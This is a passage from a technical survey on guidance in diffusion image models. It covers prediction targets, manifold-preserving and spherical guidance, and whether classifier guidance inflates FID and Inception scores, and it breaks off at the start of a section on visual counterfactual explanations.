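At each sampling step, the score pulls the sample towards realistic images while the classifier's gradient pushes it towards the label. The pull is much weaker early in sampling. Lee and Lee write a noisy sample as $z_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\epsilon$, so their $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image, the reverse of the step numbers used so far. The score is then

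$$\nabla_{z_t}\log p_t(z_t)=\frac{t\,\hat x-z_t}{(1-t)^2},$$

where $\hat x$ is the clean-image estimate. The sample moves towards a faded copy of the estimate, and the factor $1/(1-t)^2$ sets how strongly. It is 1.2 at $t=0.1$ and 100 at $t=0.9$. A push that the denoiser would quickly correct near the end can therefore carry the sample a long way near the beginning.

An early displacement also makes later predictions worse. *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata and colleagues, 2024) points out that noisy images occupy a thin shell. If the clean images lie on a flat manifold with $k$ dimensions in a space of $n$ pixel values, nearly all noisy images at step $t$ are about $\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)(n-k)}$ away from a scaled copy of that manifold. The diffusion model has trained only on images in this shell. If a push moves the sample out of the shell, the model receives an unfamiliar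 input, and the next step starts from its output for that input.

Guided samples might always look real if the score were perfect. In *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026) prove that with exact scores and sufficiently fine steps, guided samples end up close to the region of the target class at every guidance scale of 1 or more. They attribute implausible samples to errors in the learned score or to steps that are too coarse. Their proof assumes that each class fills a convex region, in which a blend of any two members is also a member. Photographs don't satisfy this, since averaging two photographs of hens produces a double exposure. In their numerical experiments, the result also held for a non-convex region, and they conjecture that it holds more widely.

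Real models always have some score error, and in the example of two separate classes from Chidambaram and colleagues, any amount of error can prevent samples that overshoot from returning to the data's region. If the mean squared error is at most $\varepsilon$, then in the worst case samples leave this region once the scale exceeds roughly $\sqrt{\log\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-8}$ raises this threshold by only about 40%, so a better diffusion model does not necessarily tolerate a much larger scale.

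A model can also produce good unguided samples when its score is not accurate enough for guidance. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies errors that have no immediate effect on the distribution for which the network learned the score. Such an error can move samples in circles, so that as many arrive at each place as leave it. Classifier-free guidance changes how the samples are distributed, so the same motion no longer keeps arrivals and departures equal.

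### What the diffusion network predicts

The accuracy of the clean-image estimate at high noise depends partly on what the network predicts. Most of the models discussed so far predict the noise $\epsilon$. Others predict the velocity, $v=x-\epsilon$, or the clean image itself. A sampler can calculate $\hat x$ from any of the three, but the calculation changes the size of the network's error:

| Network predicts | Clean-image estimate | Error multiplied by | At $t=0.1$ |
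|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | $(z_t-(1-t)\,\epsilon_\theta)/t$ | $(1-t)/t$ | 9 |
| Velocity | $z_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$ | $1-t$ | 0.9 |
| Clean image | $x_\theta$ | 1 | 1 |

In training-free guidance, the enlarged error reaches the classifier. At $t=0.01$, an error in the predicted noise is 99 times as large by then.

These factors alone would slightly favour velocity over the clean image. Lee and Lee prefer the clean image because they expect the network's error to be smaller before any multiplication. Noise is independent in every pixel value, so a network that predicts noise must get every value right, whereas clean images vary in far fewer directions. By their estimate, the error grows with the square root of the number of directions. ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels have 196,608 values but vary in only about 26 to 43 directions, so the expected error is 68 to 87 times larger for noise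 than for clean images. Velocity combines noise and the clean image, so its error should fall in between.

An ideal network would show no difference between the three targets. Near $t=0$ the sample is almost pure noise, so the noise is easy to predict. The ideal network's error shrinks in proportion to $t$, which cancels the division by $t$. The argument therefore depends on how trained networks behave, and Lee and Lee cite evidence that their noise error stays well above zero there. Even so, the effect of the division accumulates slowly over a whole run. If all three networks had the same constant error and sampling began at $t=0.01$, Lee and Lee's formulas give accumulated errors for noise, clean images and velocity in the ratio 3.6 to 0.99 to 0.49. Their estimate of the networks' own errors predicts a much larger gap than the division does.

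### A test on two crossed lines

To isolate the prediction target, Lee and Lee trained small networks that were otherwise identical. The data were points scattered closely around two crossed lines, one for each class, in a plane. They placed this plane in spaces of up to 512 dimensions, trained one network per target in each space, and used a separate classifier to guide 10,000 samples from each network towards one line. A sample counted as on the manifold if it was no farther from the line than 95% of the real points:

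| Network predicts | 2 dimensions | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 65.8% | 76.7% | 58.5% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| Velocity | 96.2% | 97.5% | 91.9% | 43.7% | 21.5% |
| Clean image | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 72.4% | 93.3% |

In 512 dimensions, the classifier assigned 87.3% of the velocity network's samples to the target class, but only 21.5% were close to the line. At least 65.8% of the samples therefore satisfied the classifier while lying off the manifold. When two half-circles replaced the lines, the three kinds of prediction ranked in the same order in 512 dimensions, with 85.8% of samples on the manifold for clean-image prediction, 11.2% for velocity and 0% for noise.

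The differences are far too large to be chance. But Lee and Lee used only one random seed, and the dip to 72.4% at 128 dimensions suggests that individual figures depend on the training run. They also projected each sample back onto the original plane before measuring its distance, so the test ignores drift in the other 510 directions. All the figures are for guided samples, so the noise network may have failed partly because it never learned the lines, with guidance making the failure worse.

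### A test on 143 bird species

For a test on real pictures, Lee and Lee matched 30 ImageNet bird classes, such as "hummingbird", with 143 species from another collection of photographs. Classifier-free guidance steered each sample towards the broad class, and the gradient of a ready-made species classifier, applied to the clean-image estimate, steered it towards one species. They evaluated the results with a different classifier. Each setting produced 9,152 images, 64 per species.

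As with the pictures of balls, FID against the whole dataset rises when guidance narrows the samples, even if every picture is perfect. Lee and Lee therefore also measured class FID, which they call Child FID, against bird photographs only. The name is slightly misleading, because they pooled about 90,000 reference photographs from a collection of 525 species, so a realistic bird of the wrong species hardly counts against a model, but a distorted bird does.

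These are the results at guidance strengths that gave nearly the same accuracy:

| Model | Predicts | Accuracy | FID against ImageNet | Class FID, no species guidance | Class FID, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-H | Clean image | 26.6% | 6.9 | 41.0 | 32.9 |
| SiT | Velocity | 26.6% | 8.2 | 41.6 | 34.7 |
| DiT | Noise | 26.7% | 6.7 | 42.8 | 38.1 |

JiT-H and DiT look equally good on accuracy and ordinary FID, but JiT-H's class FID is 5.2 points better. It was already 1.8 points better before species guidance. The guidance improved class FID for all three models, by 8.1 points for JiT-H, 6.9 for SiT and 4.7 for DiT.

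With stronger guidance, DiT reached the highest accuracy in the experiment, 29.6%, but its ordinary FID rose to 14.2. Lee and Lee show 15 randomly drawn images for each of five species at this setting. Many of DiT's pictures share a pose, a framing and a plain dark background. JiT-H's pictures lose fine detail under strong guidance but keep varied poses and settings. JiT-H's class FID fell to 30.6 at strength 8 and rose only slightly, to 31.4, at strength 10.

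PixelFlow, which predicts velocity, broke down more clearly. Its class FID improved from 44.1 to 36.2 as the strength rose to 2, then worsened to 47.7 at strength 5, while ordinary FID rose from 11.7 to 28.2. Lee and Lee regard this reversal as their best evidence that the prediction target matters most, because PixelFlow and JiT both work directly on pixels. But SiT also predicts velocity, and its class FID rose only 0.6 above its best value. SiT works on a compressed version of the image, so the space a model works in seems to matter too.

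Recall, the share of real variety that the samples cover, only partly fits the account. It reached 0.59 for JiT-H and never exceeded 0.49 for DiT. But JiT-B, the smallest version, also predicts clean images and reached only 0.37, so variety depends heavily on model size. Size doesn't explain the class FID results, where lower is better, because JiT-B reached 31.3 with 131 million parameters, while DiT reached 36.7 with 675 million.

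The order of the targets was the same with two other training-free methods, LGD and FreeDoM, and for 34 species of butterfly. The order was less clear when Lee and Lee guided images towards the style of a painting. They measured each image's distance from the style and used a classifier to check whether the original subject was still recognisable. At strength 10, the classifier still recognised 80% of JiT-H's subjects, 38% of SiT's and 1.5% of DiT's. However, the same strength does not change every model's images equally. When SiT and JiT-H came about equally close to the style, at distances of 5.32 and 5.35, the classifier recognised 71% of SiT's subjects and 64% of JiT-H's. JiT-H was ahead of SiT when guidance was weak and when it was strongest.

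Lee and Lee acknowledge that their image models differ in architecture and working space as well as in prediction target. DiT and SiT make the fairest pair because they share an architecture, training data and compressed space, although they use different samplers. SiT's class FID was 3.4 points better at equal accuracy. A fully matched comparison in pixel space isn't practical because, even without a classifier, JiT's network had an FID of 372 when its developers trained it to predict noise, compared with 8.62 when they trained it to predict clean images. All the experiments used 256 by 256 pixel images, with one run per setting. The evidence that noise prediction makes training-free guidance more fragile is good, but the advantage of clean images over velocity is less certain.

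### Checks for guided samples

Many evaluations would miss these failures. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods from 2022 to 2025. Of the measures used in those papers, they consider only precision and recall able to detect a departure from the manifold, and 15 of the papers reported neither. Four papers varied the guidance strength systematically, but Lee and Lee found none that combined this with a measure such as class FID. In some cases the same network guided the samples and scored them. Some of the papers restore damaged photographs or don't use a classifier's gradient, so the missing measures matter more for some than for others.

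Someone who guides a model with a classifier can find most of the problems with four checks:

1. Label the images with a second classifier that played no part in guidance. It should differ from the first in architecture and training data where possible, because similar networks can accept the same false pattern.
2. Compute FID against real images of the target class as well as against the whole dataset. If class FID falls while overall FID rises, the samples are probably narrowing to the class as intended. If both rise, as with PixelFlow at high strength, the images are getting worse. Sixty-four images are too few for a reliable FID, so related classes need pooling.
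3. Repeat the measurements at five or more guidance strengths, starting from zero and continuing until the images visibly deteriorate. Compare methods at equal accuracy, since equal strengths mean little across models.
4. Look at 15 or more images per class from seeds fixed beforehand, without leaving any out. Repeated poses and backgrounds are easy to see side by side, and they can appear while accuracy is still rising.

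Testing with a second classifier is the easiest of these checks to run, but it isn't enough by itself. DiT's 29.6% came from a classifier that had not guided the samples.

### Projecting the gradient onto the manifold

Instead of only measuring the damage, one can restrict the push. He and colleagues use an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder $E$ that compresses an image to a short code and a decoder $D$ that turns the code back into an image. Their manifold-preserving guidance passes the clean-image estimate through both before the loss $L$, and moves the estimate by

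$$\hat x_0\leftarrow\hat x_0-c_t\,\nabla_{\hat x_0}L\big(D(E(\hat x_0)),y\big),$$

where $c_t$ is the step size. A change in the pixels that leaves the code the same cannot affect this loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. If the autoencoder were perfect, what remained would lie along the manifold of clean images. In another version, the method moves the code and decodes the result.

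The guarantee also requires the manifold to be flat, and *Denoising as Projection* (2026) describes both assumptions as idealised. On a curved manifold, a step along the tangent leaves the surface. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 ends 0.005 outside the circle, but a step of 1 ends 0.41 outside, so only small steps are fairly safe. A real encoder is a neural network and may itself respond to some of the faint patterns that the projection is meant to remove.

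He and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 faces, guiding each towards the person in a reference photograph. Realism is the Kernel Inception Distance, a relative of FID, and the face distance comes from a face-recognition network. Lower is better for both:

| Method | Realism | Face distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.0442 | 1.391 | 3.4 s |
| FreeDoM | 0.0452 | 0.569 | 10.7 s |
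| Their method without projection | 0.0473 | 0.516 | 5.8 s |
| Gradient through the autoencoder | 0.0467 | 0.531 | 7.8 s |
| Moving the code | 0.0445 | 0.579 | 6.9 s |

Projection made the faces more realistic but weakened the match with the reference. According to Lee and Lee's survey, the same face-recognition network guided the samples and measured the match. The closer match without projection may therefore have been partly adversarial, and losing that part would not make the faces any less like the reference. The differences in realism are small and come from one table.

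Stopping the gradient at the clean-image estimate provides most of the speed, but it loses the filtering that comes from backpropagating through the diffusion model. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that adding a raw gradient can destroy the low-dimensional structure of the data, while a gradient computed through the score preserves it if the data lie in a flat subspace. Backpropagating through an accurate diffusion model therefore acts as a kind of projection without needing an autoencoder.

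Other methods estimate the manifold's directions during sampling. At each noise level, *ManifoldGD* (2026) removes the part of the guidance at right angles to the estimated manifold of noisy images. *Denoising as Projection* describes DiffStateGrad, which projects the gradient onto a small set of estimated directions, but these are not guaranteed to match the true manifold.

### Keeping each step on a sphere

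Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion*, control the length of each step instead of its direction. A random sampler adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to the denoiser's mean $\mu_t$. With $n$ pixel values, the noise almost always has a length very close to $\sqrt n\,\sigma_t$, so the next sample lies near a sphere of that radius around $\mu_t$. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels and $\sigma_t=0.1$, the radius is 44.3 and typically varies by only about 0.07. Yang and colleagues choose the point on the sphere where the loss falls most steeply:

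$$x_{t-1}=\mu_t-\sqrt n\,\sigma_t\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the clean-image estimate, taken with respect to $x_t$. The guided step is now exactly as long as an ordinary random one. It no longer depends on the size of the gradient, so nobody has to retune the strength from scratch for each loss, and the extra calculation takes almost no time.

This step leaves no randomness. To restore some variety, Yang and colleagues mix the guided direction with random noise and rescale the result to the same length. They give the guided direction a weight between 0.05 and 0.2. In runs of 1,000 steps, they also guide only once every 5 to 20 steps.

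The constraint allows much larger steps, more than 400 times the usual size at the start of sampling, which helps most when there are few steps. Yang and colleagues tested it on filling in face photographs with about 92% of the pixels missing, and measured the match with the originals in decibels, where higher is better. With 100 steps, the constraint improved DPS from 27.7 to 31.0. With 20 steps, DPS scored only 12.1, while the constrained version still reached 27.5. For faces guided towards a reference photograph, adding the constraint to FreeDoM lowered the face distance from 0.545 to 0.371 and FID from 39.6 to 34.3.

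Constraining the step to a sphere prevents oversized steps but not adversarial ones, because a step of normal length can still go in a very abnormal direction. With a weight of 0.1 and 196,608 pixel values, the constrained step moves the image about 49 standard deviations along the gradient, compared with about one for random noise. If the gradient consists of faint static, the constraint does not remove it.

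Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces variety and that mixing in noise does not fully solve this. It also needs a sampler that adds noise, because without noise the sphere shrinks to a point. They test it on restoration, style, segmentation maps and faces, but not on class labels, where repetitive pictures are hardest to detect from accuracy alone.

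## Do quality scores rise because the scoring network is fooled?

The case for classifier guidance rests largely on FID and the Inception Score, which both depend on the Inception classifier. Ho and Salimans asked whether guidance improves them "simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers". The guiding classifier's gradient may leave faint patterns in the image that also affect Inception, as some adversarial examples transfer to networks other than the one under attack. Even without such patterns, guidance can raise the Inception Score by making images easier to classify, whether or not they look more real.

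In Dai and colleagues' tests, wrong labels seldom carried over from the guiding classifier to Inception-v3. But FID compares averages over thousands of images, so a consistent shift in Inception's features could change the score without changing any labels.

### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans tested whether the scores also rise with classifier-free guidance, in which one diffusion model predicts the noise both with and without the label. During training, they replaced the label with an empty token in a random 10%, 20% or 50% of cases and changed nothing else. The network learns to predict the noise in noisy images of hens when given the label "hen", and in noisy images of any kind when given the empty token. Rates of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and 50% was worse.

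The sampler runs the network twice at each step and pushes the sample away from what the model would draw without a label. The weight $w$ sets the strength of this push, and $w=0$ gives the ordinary conditional model.

If the predictions were exact, the push would follow the gradient of the implicit classifier. In the two-Gaussian example, subtracting the unconditional score from the score of the "plus" class gives the classifier's gradient, $1-\tanh x$.

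Learned predictions break this correspondence. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the difference between the predictions includes a small rotating error, $0.1\,(-x_2,\,x_1)$. A sample that moved once around a circle of radius 1 would gain $0.1\times2\pi\approx0.63$ in log-probability from this error and return to where it started. No classifier can give one point two different log-probabilities, so no classifier has this gradient. Training a noise-prediction network does not rule out such errors.

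Ho and Salimans conclude that their sampler's steps "do not resemble classifier gradients at all". This is too strong, because a small rotating error leaves the steps very close to a gradient, and a more accurate model brings them closer. Their argument works better as the weaker claim that no network trained to classify images contributes a gradient, so any static in such a network's gradient cannot enter the picture that way.

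These are their results on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps and 50,000 images for each value:

| $w$ | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 2 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

At 64 by 64 pixels, Ho and Salimans's classifier-free guidance gave its best FID at $w=0.1$, lowering it from 1.80 to 1.55. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier had lowered FID from 5.91 to 2.97 at 128 by 128. Ho and Salimans used the same architecture, with settings that Dhariwal and Nichol had tuned for classifier guidance, so the comparison doesn't favour the classifier-free method. However, that method needs two passes through the diffusion model per step. With 128 steps, which makes the total computation roughly equal, its best FID at 128 by 128 was 3.02, about the same as with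 a classifier.

Gains of this size therefore don't require a classifier's gradient. But two samplers can reach the same FID for different reasons, so part of the drop from 5.91 to 2.97 could still be adversarial. Testing this would require scoring classifier-guided images with a network that has no connection to ImageNet labels, which Ho and Salimans did not do. The human survey by Kawar and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it compared two guiding classifiers and included no unguided images.

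The table also supports the simpler explanation for a high Inception Score. Between $w=0.3$ and $w=4$, the score rises from 158 to 421, while FID becomes almost nine times worse. The samples become more alike, and Ho and Salimans note that strong guidance saturates their colours. The score of 421 therefore means the pictures are very easy to label, but it is little evidence of whether they look like photographs.

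### What lowers FID

FID compares generated images with real ones, but its features lie one linear layer before Inception's logits, so they mostly describe evidence for ImageNet's labels. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, looked for the parts of a picture that affect FID most. They computed the statistics of 49,999 generated faces, added one more face, and traced the effect on FID back to regions of that picture. ImageNet has no class for faces, and the regions that affected FID most usually lay outside the face, on whatever had led Inception to classify the picture as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard".

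They then lowered FID without changing a single pixel. They generated 250,000 pictures with StyleGAN2, a GAN, and gave each picture a weight. Gradient descent adjusted the weights until the weighted mean and covariance of the Inception features were as close as possible to those of real photographs. Finally, they drew 50,000 pictures at random according to the weights and measured the same kind of distance with four networks:

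| Pictures | Inception (FID) | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | −66.4% | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| Cats | −63.0% | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
| Places | −72.3% | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
| Dogs | −42.2% | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

The 60% drop in FID, which would normally be a breakthrough, mostly disappears when measured with the features of SwAV or CLIP, neither of which learned ImageNet's labels. SwAV learned without labels, and CLIP learned from pictures with captions. The pictures with the largest weights had visible faults about as often as those with the smallest.

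The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, a GAN trained with the help of a pretrained ImageNet classifier, reached about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2, but it produced many more distorted faces and did clearly worse when the distance was measured in CLIP features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that using such classifiers in sampling affects FID similarly, although they didn't test this. Their suspicion is less convincing for ImageNet than for faces, since a model asked for a hen should reproduce the features Inception uses to recognise hens.

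They don't recommend giving up FID. They consider a very high value a reliable sign of failure, and they think an improvement from tuning a single model usually means better pictures. FID is most likely to mislead when comparing different architectures or training methods. By that standard, it is more trustworthy for choosing one sampler's guidance scale than for comparing classifier guidance with classifier-free guidance.

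An optimiser with direct access to Inception can go much further. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from 512 images of noise and changed their pixels only to match the mean and covariance of ImageNet's Inception features. The results still look like noise, yet their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs. (Both values are high because the sets are small.) This is possible because FID depends only on the mean and covariance, so two very different distributions can have an FID of zero. Larger samples don't solve the problem. Chen built artificial features that form two clusters but have the same mean and covariance as those of CIFAR-10 photographs. With 25,000 samples, the artificial features had an FID of 2.00, compared with 1.99 for real photographs.

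So pixel patterns can score well on FID without depicting anything. A guided sampler is a much weaker optimiser of FID, since its gradient comes from a different network and concerns one label at a time, and the diffusion model's score steers it away from unrealistic patterns. A generator trained on FID itself falls between these two cases. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, keeping running statistics over many batches and sending the gradient through the current batch of about 1,000 images. Their one-step generator reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, while real photographs from the validation set score 1.68. By this measure, the generated pictures are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are, although people can still tell the generated pictures from real ones.

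The training made the pictures look better, so it did more than fool the scoring network. But when Yang and colleagues trained on the features of newer networks, the pictures looked better still, even though their FID was worse. They also measured the distance with each of six networks, divided it by the distance of the validation photographs, and averaged the results. A value of 1 would match those photographs, and their best model reached 1.89. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the name "Fréchet hacking" for this pattern, in which a generator improves quickly on the features it trains on and much more slowly on others.

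Precision and recall, which the guidance papers report alongside FID, are also flawed. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of such measures on simple cases with known answers, and every measure failed many of them. Excluding two tests meant for tabular data, the version of precision used in guidance papers passed 7 of 12 tests, and recall passed 4.

Two of the failures are relevant to guidance. All the measures missed a large difference in one dimension when the distributions in many other dimensions were identical, because the other dimensions together contribute far more to the distance between two points. The measures could also miss an adversarial pattern that always shifts the same few features. Recall also failed when nine of ten clusters became rarer together. The few samples left in a cluster have large spheres around them that can still cover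 the whole cluster, so recall may understate how rare guidance makes an unusual pose.

The tests use artificial data, and real images may behave differently, but Räisä and colleagues argue that a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They accept that an imperfect measure can be useful, but advise against using any of the measures they tested to decide whether a model is good in absolute terms.

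### Gains in features learned without labels

A better check is to repeat the measurement with DINOv2, a network that learned its features without labels. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, report both distances for ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, with the guidance strength tuned separately for each. "Limited" means that classifier-free guidance acts only at medium noise levels:

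| Guidance | FID, small model | DINOv2 distance, small model | FID, large model | DINOv2 distance, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 68.64 | 1.91 | 42.84 |
| Classifier-free | 2.23 | 52.32 | 1.81 | 33.09 |
| Classifier-free, limited | 1.68 | 46.25 | 1.40 | 29.16 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 36.67 | 1.25 | 24.18 |

Classifier-free guidance lowered FID by 13% for the small model and 5% for the large one, and the DINOv2 distance by 24% and 23%. Percentages from different feature spaces aren't strictly comparable, but if the gain came mainly from satisfying an ImageNet classifier, we would expect FID to fall more than the DINOv2 distance, as it did in the experiment with weighted pictures. This is good evidence that classifier-free guidance improves the images themselves. None of these papers reports the same measurement for classifier guidance.

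Karras and colleagues also explain the improvement. Training penalises a diffusion model heavily for leaving out any real image, so a network of limited size spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces broken pictures. The unconditional model has the harder task and spreads its probability even more widely. For the small model, FID is 11.67 without labels and 2.56 with them. The difference between the two predictions therefore points towards both the requested class and the region the better model has learned well. In terms of the implicit classifier, the sampler raises the odds that a sample came from the better model instead of the worse one.

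Autoguidance keeps only this second effect. It replaces the unconditional model with a smaller, less trained version of the main model, which receives the same label:

$$\tilde D=D_{\text{bad}}+w\,(D_{\text{good}}-D_{\text{bad}}),$$

where each $D$ is a model's clean-image estimate and $w=1$ means no guidance. Both models aim at the same class, so the push no longer favours whatever sets that class apart from the others. In the examples that Karras and colleagues show, castles and palaces keep more varied compositions than with classifier-free guidance.

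One test of the explanation used deliberately damaged copies of a good model. Dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, raised the model's FID from 2.56 to 4.98 at a rate of 5% and to 15.00 at 10%. Guiding the 5% model with the 10% model brought FID back to 2.55. Damaging both models with extra input noise instead gave a similar result. When one model had dropout and the other had extra noise, guidance didn't help at all. For guidance to help, the worse model must therefore make the same kind of errors as the better one, only larger.

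Autoguidance also works without labels. It lowered the small unconditional model's FID from 11.67 to 3.86 and its DINOv2 distance from 209.5 to 90.4. The implicit classifier in this case doesn't distinguish between kinds of object, so the gain can't come from favouring one class over another.

Other methods get similar effects more simply. In *No Training, No Problem*, Sadat, Kansy and colleagues (2024) replaced the unconditional prediction with the same model's prediction for a random label and got almost the same pictures as with classifier-free guidance. They also improved images without using labels, by comparing the model's usual prediction with one made after they altered the noise-level information it received. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes creating the bad model by switching on dropout in the main one. This proposal needs strong evidence, because Karras and colleagues had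 found that artificially damaging a model in this way didn't produce a useful guide unless the main model was already damaged in the same way.

### Strong guidance without a classifier

Guidance without a classifier avoids one source of adversarial patterns, but a large guidance scale still causes harm. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that guidance overshoots its target, and their proofs apply with or without a classifier because both methods follow the same equation when the scores are exact.

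Their proof that samples can leave the data's region replaces the two learned scores, beyond some distant point, with values that cancel the sampler's motion, so a sample that gets there stops. Noisy real data almost never reach that point, so the average error of the scores stays tiny, and only strong guidance carries samples that far. However, the proof gives no practical limit on the guidance scale $w$. The stopping point is $\ln(w)/32$ and the class ends at 2, so a sample can stop beyond the class only if $w$ exceeds $e^{64}$, or about $6\times10^{27}$.

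Their experiment with Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier is more useful in practice. They guided an unconditional ImageNet model towards "tiger" and other classes and measured how far the finished pixel values fell outside the permitted range of 0 to 255 before clipping. The largest guidance scale that kept all values within range was 5, and its images looked best to them. Larger scales produced odd-looking images. The check takes almost no extra computation, though they judged image quality by eye on small sets.

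Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, show that classifier-free guidance does harm even with perfect denoisers. In their one-dimensional example, the requested class has two clusters. Strong guidance pushes samples far outside the data early in sampling, and one cluster almost vanishes from the results. Turning guidance off at high noise brings it back. The example uses no trained network, so the lost variety can't come from a fooled classifier or from errors in the score. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds a related problem in models that fill in hidden symbols instead of removing noise. In its worked example, the samples don't follow the intended sharpened distribution at any positive guidance strength.

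On ImageNet, the limited version reached its best FID for the large model with guidance in only 6 of 32 steps. Most of the improvement in the DINOv2 distance came from higher recall, with little change in precision. FID alone wouldn't have revealed this. Chen points out that FID stays the same if the real and generated images are swapped, so a high value can mean that the samples are either too scattered or too alike. Chen's measure adds a sign to distinguish the two, and it marks strongly guided samples from two large ImageNet models as too alike. Computing FID within a class, as Lee and Lee did, makes distorted pictures easier to detect but still relies on Inception's features.

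Text-to-image models often use much stronger guidance, with a constant $w$ of about 7.5, which can cause artefacts and oversaturated colours. Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, train a small network to choose $w$ at each step based on the prompt, noise level and current sample. The usual training loss is unsuitable because it is lowest without guidance. They therefore train a second network to tell guided samples from real images with the same amount of noise, and the first network learns to choose $w$ so that guided samples are harder to distinguish from real ones. The method gave better results than constant guidance and earlier schedules on text-to-image benchmarks.

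This brings back the resemblance to GANs that worried Ho and Salimans, because the training signal again comes from a network that scores images. An optional term also rewards agreement with the prompt. If CLIP measures that agreement, a CLIP score becomes a less independent test. But the small network controls only one number per step and can't add an arbitrary pattern to the pixels, so it is far less able to fool a scoring network than a classifier's input gradient is.

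Networks trained to predict human preferences also have this problem. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that two common ones, HPSv2 and ImageReward, are strongly biased towards images made with a large guidance scale. It attributes this to people's preference for vivid colours, which strong guidance produces. A new guidance method can therefore score higher just because it has the same effect as a larger scale, and ordinary classifier-free guidance often matches or beats such methods when its scale is raised.

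## What plug-and-play classifiers are used for

Classifier-free guidance can only follow labels that the generative model saw during training. This is rarely a problem for common image classes, but it would be for a laboratory that measures 2,000 new variants of a protein after someone else has trained the model. Xiong, Gaur and colleagues (2025) warn in *ProteinGuide* that fine-tuning on so few examples can erase some of what the model learned from far larger collections. The laboratory can instead train a separate predictor on the new measurements and use it to steer the model without changing it. If the laboratory later wants a different level of protein activity, it can change the target and sample again.

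A separate classifier is also necessary when people want to find out what that classifier responds to, because its gradient has to steer the picture.

### Counterfactual explanations

A visual counterfactual explains a classifier's decision by showing a small, realistic change to a photograph that would change its label. If a classifier labels a picture "horse", the counterfactual for "zebra" might add stripes. An adversarial change also produces the label "zebra", but it doesn't show people which visible features the classifier uses, so it would be misleading to present it as an explanation.

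Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, generate such images for ImageNet classifiers. They add noise to the photograph up to step 100 of 200, which keeps its rough layout, and then denoise it under guidance. The diffusion model has no class labels, so that information about the target class comes only from classifiers. As in other training-free methods, the classifier receives the clean-image estimate. A second gradient keeps the result close to the original photograph:

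$$\mu_t \leftarrow \mu_t+\Sigma_t\,\lVert\mu_t\rVert\left(0.1\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}-0.15\,\frac{\nabla_{x_t} d}{\lVert\nabla_{x_t} d\rVert}\right).$$

Here $g$ is the class gradient and $d$ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the original and the clean-image estimate. Dividing each gradient by its length lets the same two weights work for different photographs and classifiers.

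When $g$ came from Swin, an accurate classifier trained without attacks, the pictures hardly changed, although Swin gave them the target label. Augustin and colleagues therefore brought in a helper, an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier they want to explain and $w$ the helper's gradient. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the sampler follows $w$. Otherwise it follows the nearest direction on a cone of 30° around $v$:

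$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}+\sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. This is the cone projection. A small step along $u$ still raises the explained classifier's log-probability, at 87% of the fastest possible rate.

The projection usually leaves most of any noise in $v$ in place, although Augustin and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce that noise. In a space with 196,608 dimensions, two unrelated gradients are usually almost at right angles, and then $u$ is 0.87 times the direction of $v$ plus 0.5 times the direction of $w$. The recognisable features come from the helper, which raises the question of whether the picture shows the features that the helper associates with a zebra or those used by the classifier that $v$ comes from.

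Augustin and colleagues' user study doesn't test this, because they were explaining the adversarially trained ResNet-50 itself and so didn't need the projection. Twenty people judged the changes meaningful in 62.0% of their method's images, compared with 48.4% for an earlier method that changes pixels directly and 38.7% for an earlier diffusion method. They called 34.7% of the new method's images realistic, compared with 52.2% for the earlier diffusion method. Augustin and colleagues explain that people could call an image realistic whether or not it showed the target class.

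### A test with an untrained network

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the cone projection with other classifiers as judges. They generated 92,400 images in all. The main comparison uses six pairs of related classes, such as cheetah and leopard, with 50 photographs for each pair. The table gives the share of images that received the target label from the explained classifier and from the judges. The ranges cover four or five judges:

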